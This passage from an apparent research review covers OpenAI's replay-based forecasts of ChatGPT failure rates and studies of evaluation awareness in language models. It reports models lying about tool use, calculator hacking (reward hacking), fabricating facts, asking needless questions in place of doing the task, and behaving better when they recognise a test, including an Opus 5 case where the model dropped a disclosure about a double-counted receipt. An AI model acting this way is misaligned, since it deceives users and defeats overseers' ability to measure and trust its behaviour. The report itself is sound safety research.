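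Excluding ties, models trained on older prompts won about 46% of comparisons overall, but they did worse as the time gap grew. In one case, a model trained on the first four periods won 30% of comparisons and lost 53% against an oracle trained on data that ran four periods further.

The distance between prompts cannot fully explain the loss rates. Prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet models lost about twice as often across user groups. This is partly due to the study's design. The oracle for a later period also trained on earlier prompts, so the two models being compared shared much of their training data, while the models for different user groups did not.

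Repeated templates may also have widened the gaps. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but not near-copies, and the same template turned up several times when they read a sample of prompts from high-volume users. The training data for an oracle on that group could therefore have included prompts almost identical to the test prompts. To show how prompts became more elaborate over time, Seegmiller and Preum used a request to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney, and that request is the second most common template in Hicke and Tomlinson's list.

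The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts and then offers it to different customers. Each model learned to follow instructions using only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts. Developers train general-purpose assistants on far more varied data, so a new group of users is less likely to make requests unlike anything in training. The largest model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, lost about as often as the smaller ones, but each model competed with an oracle of its own size, so this doesn't show that scale makes no difference.

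Seegmiller and Preum compared two models on the same new prompts, but they also left out the most important measurement for behavioral assurance, a comparison of one model's results on old and new prompts. A model could perform worse than its oracle and still fail no more often than its original test predicted. Checking this requires forecasting the failure rate from older traffic and counting failures in newer traffic, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

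## Forecasting failure rates from replayed ChatGPT conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used people's many conversations with the previous ChatGPT model to forecast how often a new one would fail. They then counted the new model's failures in real use, which allowed a comparison missing from Seegmiller and Preum's study. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, tests the new model on recent production traffic, so it should work best when people keep sending similar messages.

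### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is the conversation prefix.
2. Have the new model, called the candidate, write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
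3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and have a grader model label the replies. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

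For example, someone might have asked the old model how to get revenge on a neighbor, received a refusal, and reworded the request. The candidate receives this whole exchange, including the refusal, and answers the reworded request. In real use, the candidate would have written the earlier reply too, and the person might have reacted differently to it. The replay also stops after a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the forecasts did not meaningfully improve.

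One random sample of prefixes can be used for every kind of failure on the list, because nobody picks the prefixes to provoke a particular failure. Real prefixes also give the candidate model few clues that it is being tested.

### Four models and twenty kinds of failure

The study covers four "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 took place between March 12 and March 26, 2026, after GPT-5.4 was released, and about 200,000 came from each of the other three models.

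The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, sexual material and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. All of these failures are rare. The most common one for GPT-5.4 was stating something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicated that it was not true, which occurred in about 0.3% of replies.

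For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out after the fact what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they filed forecasts in a public registry before release. After the release, they improved the replay system and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The study's main results use the April forecasts, with later corrections to the figures for the rival methods. The April forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

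A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than forecasts that take less work, so the researchers compared theirs with two alternatives. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, covering nine of the harmful-content categories. Scores on this test are not failure rates in ordinary use, so for each category the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithms of three earlier models' test scores to the logarithms of their real rates. The other alternative assumes that nothing changes and uses the previous model's measured rate as the forecast.

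### How close the forecasts came

The table gives eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies. An error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the real rate.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
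| Confirmation hacking (needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The best result was for lying about tools, which became three times as common with the new model, almost exactly as the replay predicted. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

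Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. Some failures are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

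The replay was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), pooled over three releases, and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The two methods gave different answers in five of these cases, and the replay was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so that test could not register a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 kinds of failure, including those that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the replay got the direction right for about 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

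### The test against assuming no change

The researchers had registered a stricter comparison in advance. If graders find $K$ failures among $N$ real replies, a forecast rate $p$ gets the score

$$-\frac{K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}.$$

A low score means the forecast made the observed count unsurprising. For each of the 20 categories, the researchers subtracted the score for assuming no change from the score for the replay. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers therefore calculated the average difference for each of the roughly one million ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the 20 differences. In 66% of them, the average was at least as favorable to the replay as the real one ($p = 0.66$), so the test gave no support to the claim that the replay was better overall.

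Three failure types dominate this result because the score gives most weight to common failures and large errors. The replay lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but its gain on lying about tools was almost as large as its loss on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favored the replay. The test is therefore weak evidence that the replay has no advantage, but OpenAI has not demonstrated one.

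Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was more accurate than the no-change assumption was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the no-change assumption is off by at least that factor in those categories by definition, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. In the other nine categories, the replay was more accurate in only three. Still, a developer deciding on a release mainly wants warning of a large change, which the no-change assumption can never give.

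The replay gave a more accurate rate than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). The researchers do not count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they filed before release were not significantly more accurate than assuming no change ($p = 0.64$) or using Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.13$). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave a more favorable account, reporting the 92% but not the failed comparison.

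### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model would use its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

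When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations and ran the audit, it found calculator hacking. This is an advantage of the method, since nobody had written a test for that behavior and GPT-5 had not been doing it. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is limited, though, because it rests on one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new failures. To estimate how common an undetected failure could be, the researchers assumed that the audit catches any new failure that appears at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. A failure with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. If there were ten such failures, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004% for a clean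 sample of this size, seven times lower, but only if the audit reliably caught failures that appeared just once.

The replay's worst forecast was for the same behavior, calculator hacking. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2. Chance cannot explain the gap, because 100,000 faithful replays would have produced about 35 cases at the true rate.

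### Unfaithful replays and changed prompts

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the rate when it replies afresh to prefixes from its own traffic, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. They made three comparisons:

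- **Environment error** is the gap between $r(5.4\to5.4)$ and $r(5.4)$. The model and the prompts are the same, so apart from chance the gap comes from differences between the replay and the product.
- **Prefix error** is the gap between $r(5.4\to5.2)$ and $r(5.4\to5.4)$. The model and the replay system are the same, and only the source of the prefixes differs.
- **Full forecast error** is the gap between $r(5.4\to5.2)$ and $r(5.4)$, which is the error a developer would face in practice.

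The ratios multiply:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

Errors can therefore cancel. If old prefixes double the estimated failure rate and an unfaithful replay halves it, the forecast is correct despite both errors.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different system from the one in the product, which they say they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different pages on the day of the replay, and a coding agent may depend on files and services that have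 since changed. The researchers therefore used a second model to imitate the coding agent's tools.

The small prefix error fits the evidence from Bing Copilot, where a large change in the mix of requests could leave the overall failure rate almost the same. Fresher data might reduce the error further, because the GPT-5.2 conversations came from a window that ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. In the earlier releases, the median category varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated the instructions it gives its models during these periods, so changes in users' messages may explain only part of the weekly variation.

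### New capabilities and new uses

The factor of 2.5 is the largest prefix error among 20 categories in one release, and changed prompts could produce larger errors in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, and people used them within a few months of each other. The researchers also removed conversations with file attachments and all use of OpenAI's coding agent from both sets, so the comparison would not have shown whether people had begun to use GPT-5.4 for new kinds of work with files or code.

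A new capability can also bring kinds of input that the old traffic didn't contain. If OpenAI let ChatGPT buy things with a user's credit card, replays of old conversations would include no mistaken orders, however often the model made them in actual use. Williams and colleagues likewise warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to sudden, large changes in what a model can do.

Improved capabilities can also change how people write to a model, even when no feature is added. If people trust a better model more, they may give it bigger tasks and check its work less. Each message might look familiar, but long tasks with vague instructions could become much more common.

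### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has also published such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some bad replies, but it later measured 63.4 per 100,000. It had revised its pipeline in the meantime, so this comparison is only rough.

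The forecasts have since become harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, describes the pipeline as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, and forecasts about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Most of the drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades, because when OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both models, it found significant changes in only two kinds of disallowed content, neither of which was harassment. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the attention to typical production traffic but complained that many of the measurements are incompatible with those in past cards.

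The same changes kept OpenAI from checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release. OpenAI decided that a fair comparison wasn't feasible and promised to prioritize one in future system cards. So the next model after those in the study did not get the fifth step, which turns a test result into a forecast that can be shown to be wrong.

OpenAI checked the replay environment by running GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures leave out any error from changed prompts, so they are not the expected error of the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now bases its predictions on comparisons between two simulations, which removes any bias that affects both models equally but not all of a bias that affects one more than the other.

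The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This result is less reassuring because the earlier replays missed about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. To rely on it, one would need to know that the revised environment reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat conversations instead. To test this, Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

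This result is better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old and came from unusual users. An auditor could use such forecasts to learn roughly which failures are common, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets a numerical limit. The companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two earlier models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

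Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the mean error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. The error grew more for some kinds of failure. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader has to know that the model was unsure.

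Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for failures related to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report raw errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misaligned behavior, which include these six. The two numbers must come from different ways of averaging, and a few extreme ratios may account for most of the 37. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because the six categories also did significantly worse on a score that allows for small counts.

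The likely reason is that WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new model's peculiar behaviors if they include situations that trigger them.

Researchers can also use a public set of prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Petri, an Anthropic tool, generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misconduct. For the 11 models with published Petri results, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly the same (rank correlation 0.97).

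Ordinary chats may therefore partly indicate how models behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious misconduct. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking.

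### Missing traffic, shared graders and rare failures

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, so some failures could be more common in the excluded conversations than in the included ones.

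A forecast can also match the measured rate when the graders are wrong, because the same graders label both the replays and the real conversations. If they miss half of all harassment in both, the forecast and the measured rate can still agree, but both will be half the true rate.

False alarms matter most for rare failures. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000. That is more than the measured rate for GPT-5.4 in several categories, including self-harm (3.7) and extremism (4.6).

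Several of the categories also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. For instance, a fabricated fact counts only if the reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a model deceived people without revealing it in its reasoning, both the forecast and the later measurement would miss the deception. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model's monitorability (how well an observer can infer its behavior from its reasoning) is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Forecasts that rely on reading the reasoning may therefore be less dependable for the newer model.

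OpenAI also chose the categories, ran the replays and counted the outcomes, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on its private data. The public registration limits how far the researchers could have adjusted their forecasts to fit the results. They also disclosed mistakes that had made their method look better. For example, they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption seem much less accurate than it was. These are good reasons to trust the reporting, but an independent team with access to the logs would provide stronger evidence.

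Finally, a replay of ordinary traffic, like any test, can miss failures that are too rare for its sample size. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies. Based on Chatterji and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT's consumer traffic in June 2025, such a failure would happen about 260 times a day.

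Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to provoke a serious failure, and weighting the results to correct for the skewed sample. This could make a million replays far more informative, if the researchers can guess which conversations are dangerous. It would still miss failures that occur only on inputs that the old traffic doesn't contain, so they recommend keeping red-teaming and other targeted tests for the most serious risks.

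## Models that can tell a test from real use

Even a test that matches real use in topic, language and length can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested.

### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Suppose a model recognizes a share $d$ of its test runs as tests. It fails at a rate $g$ in those runs and at a rate $f$ in the rest. The test then measures

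$$R_{\text{test}} = (1-d)\,f + d\,g.$$

If the model rarely mistakes a real conversation for a test, its failure rate in use is close to $f$. In the worst case for the tester, the model never fails when it recognizes a test, so $g$ is zero and the failure rate in use is $R_{\text{test}}/(1-d)$. A model that recognizes half of its tests would then fail twice as often in use as in testing, and one that recognizes 99% would fail 100 times as often. If a model recognizes every test, testing measures only $g$, and no number of clean trials puts a limit on $f$.

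If a model completes 100,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is normally 0.003%. If the model recognized 99% of the trials as tests, only the other 1,000 would be evidence about real use, and the bound would be 0.3%. This assumes that the model is as likely to recognize the tests it would otherwise fail as the ones it would pass anyway. Extreme scenarios may be both easier to recognize and more likely to provoke a failure, in which case the tests would understate the failure rate even more.

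Adding topics, languages or users to a test doesn't help with a model that can recognize tests if every new case still looks like one. By contrast, a tester concerned about new hospitals or cameras can include more of them in the test. Better models also tended to score higher on new cameras, but a better model may be able to recognize a test from subtler cues.

When Anthropic ran tests meant to provoke Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, the model often said that it was being tested. According to the system card, which Willison quotes on his blog, the tests were many variants of three scenarios. Anthropic therefore expected that the model recognized the tests even when it didn't say so, and chose not to report the full results.

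Evaluation awareness undermines a test only if the model can tell the test from real use, does so without being asked, and behaves differently as a result. The evidence is strongest that models can tell the difference and weakest that this changes their behavior.

### Telling tests apart on request

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using real conversations and six kinds of traditional test. The tests included a mathematics competition, coding tasks, and alignment tests, which check for scheming and cheating on tasks. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest results among the groups of tests.

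| Measure | Traditional tests (%) | Production traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100 | 5.38 |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80 (alignment tests only) | 0.018 |
| The model's reasoning discusses grading or oversight from outside the scenario ("metagaming") | 0.84–76.0 | 0.12 |

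Only the first row concerns the ability to tell a test from real use. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported this ability in earlier models. The classifier receives the whole transcript in a fresh conversation and must label it as a test or real use.

GPT-5.2 seems to have relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, since people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. These mistakes would do little to protect users, because a model that behaved well only in conversations it classified as tests could still misbehave in about 95% of real ones.

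Competition problems and everyday chats differ in subject, so a model can tell them apart without knowing how developers run tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a harder comparison in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. UK AISI paired real deployment data with synthetic reproductions of the same data and asked models which was which. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 86% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. Comparing two versions side by side is easier than judging a single test, but imitating the subject matter of real use isn't enough to hide a test from these models.

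### Noticing a test without being asked

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but its reasoning included remarks about being in an alignment test in only 26.80% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 1.20% in the other. Even the lower of these rates is 67 times the rate in production. Williams and colleagues found no such remarks in the capability tests.

Opus 5 shows the same gap. In UK AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs, compared with 2.8% when it had to continue a run in which sabotage had already begun. UK AISI attributes these low rates mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic.

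Training can make a model say more often that it is being tested, even when nobody intends this. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined an experimental run that was part of training OpenAI's o3 model and came before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during this run, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

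Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test. It includes any reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that aren't part of the scenario's story, whether or not the model has a view on whether it is in a test or real use. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also became more common in a scenario where reasoning length barely changed.

Incentives also affect how much a model reasons about an evaluation. In one scenario, OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training, but it did not increase in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. The rate of such reasoning in one scenario may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even for the same model.

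*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models and found that, in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misconduct, most almost never mentioned being tested. Removing instructions that told the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the remaining mentions, even in capable models. Anthropic found such remarks significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but Opus 5, released a month later, made fewer than Sonnet 5, and Anthropic says it is unclear why.

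### What silence in the reasoning shows

If a model always wrote down that it had recognized a test, these rates would set an upper limit on its failure rate in use. At 26.80%, that limit would be 1/(1 − 0.268), or about 1.4, times the failure rate in the test. At 9.8%, it would be about 1.1 times. But if the model also recognizes tests without writing it down, the written rate is only a lower limit on $d$, and the calculation gives no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

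A drop in the metagaming a model puts into words is hard to interpret, as one of OpenAI's scenarios shows. It tests whether a model that has to record measurements above a permitted threshold will falsify them. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to put its metagaming into words. In a different scenario, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, so safety training had not removed it in general.

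Researchers can check a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. In each model's best layer, a random prompt from an honesty benchmark scored as more test-like than a random WildChat prompt over 70% of the time.

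The models rarely mentioned this distinction, and a judge model found no stated awareness of testing in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The internal score barely predicted which prompts would lead to a remark about testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. A reply that doesn't mention testing is therefore weak evidence about the internal score. The benchmark and WildChat also differ in subject, so the score may partly reflect topic.

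Anthropic found a more specific example in an early version of Opus 5. The model was checking expenses and noticed that summing two charges would count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced phrases about a grader who might be lenient, although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note. Anthropic found this case by searching transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so it is evidence that such cases occur but not of how often.

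*Value Leakage* (2026) warns that when companies publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, those summaries may omit remarks about testing that appear in the full reasoning.

If a monitor finds no plan to deceive testers in a model's written reasoning, that is some evidence against a complicated plan, which the model may need to write out. But a learned habit of behaving well in anything that looks like a test would not need to appear in the text. UK AISI says there is evidence that models can, to some extent, recognize a test and act on that without saying so, so it isn't confident that Opus 5's good results represent its behavior in deployment.

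### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that mentions a test and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same.

The simplest way for a model to learn that it is being tested is to be told. *Value Leakage* studied whether models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation, bias fell greatly and remarks about testing increased in almost all the models. The models responded to being told about the test, but the note may also have worked as a hint to be careful. Without the note, most models showed little or no clear sign of evaluation awareness, so awareness may not have distorted the study's main results much.

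Telling a model that it is not in a test can have a large effect too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker in response to signs of evaluation. Telling the model in one sentence that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. Since the researchers trained this behavior into the model, the experiment shows that a model can act on a belief about whether it is being tested, but not that ordinary models do.

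Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to suppress these representations, it mentioned testing much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says this is exactly what one would expect if the model's good behavior had depended on those representations.

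Part of the increase may have another explanation, because a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be easier to trick, in a test or in real use. Suppressing a representation can also damage a model in other ways. When Heidari and colleagues altered activations strongly, one of their models sometimes returned empty replies.

Later experiments found smaller effects or none. Anthropic repeated the suppression with Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and limited effects elsewhere (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed awareness of being tested in two models and found no increase in self-preservation in either. This null result depends on how well the suppression worked, which the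 researchers checked by searching the models' reasoning for words such as "test" and "evaluate".

Anthropic has reported only modest behavioral effects so far for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These are the developer's own judgments, but they agree with the direction of the published experiments since Sonnet 4.5.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests about national security and public safety 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A test could therefore overstate the danger if the model takes it for a test of instruction-following. Suppressing all test awareness at once would mix the two effects, and a small overall change could hide two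 large ones in opposite directions.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Declining is reasonable when nobody has measured how awareness of testing affects that model's behavior, because experiments so far have found different effects across models and kinds of misconduct.

### Tests that look like real use

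The strongest counter-evidence concerns the tests rather than the models. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 replay its own past conversations, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in production. A classifier therefore labeled at most about 14% of the replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. Explicit mentions of being tested appeared in at most about 0.05% of the replays.

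Replaying an older model's conversations also worked well on the one measure with a forecast. Replays of GPT-5.2's conversations led to a forecast that 2.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in real use would include a statement that the model was in an evaluation. The actual rate was 2.2, and GPT-5.2's own rate had been 10.3.

These results limit where the argument about cues applies, but they don't contradict it. If a model can't distinguish a replay from a real conversation, it can't behave well only in the replay. Evaluators have to check whether each new model can tell the two apart, because a better classifier might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

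Agents are harder to test this way because a simulated tool can reveal the test. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings for the same session, one real and one with simulated tools. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool outputs, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might be better at identifying the real ending.

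Testers usually still have to invent situations to test for rare and serious misconduct, such as blackmail or sabotaging safety research. Among the traditional tests in Williams and colleagues' study, the invented alignment scenarios were the ones in which GPT-5.2 said it was being tested.

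## Long-running agents and the tests that missed their failures

People write most of a chatbot's inputs. An agent gets its task from a person, but most of what it reads after that results from its own actions. When a coding agent runs a program, it next reads the output or error message. If it damages a file in step 20, it may have to work with the damaged file in step 200.

Two agents given the same tasks can therefore receive different inputs. Suppose an old model stops and reports back whenever it finds a locked folder, while its replacement looks for the data elsewhere. The replacement will read files and error messages that appear nowhere in the old model's records, even though users' requests haven't changed.

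Write $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ for the distributions of situations the two models get into when each does the tasks itself, and $L_{\text{new}}(s)$ for the new model's average loss in situation $s$. A test on recorded situations measures the first of these quantities, but the risk in use is the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}[L_{\text{new}}(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{new}}}[L_{\text{new}}(s)].$$

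Importance weights can't easily close this gap. A tester can't calculate them without running the new model to see how often it reaches each situation. No weight can correct for situations the old model never reached, because the test has no examples of them.

### How risk grows with the length of a task

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one such action in a task of $n$ steps is

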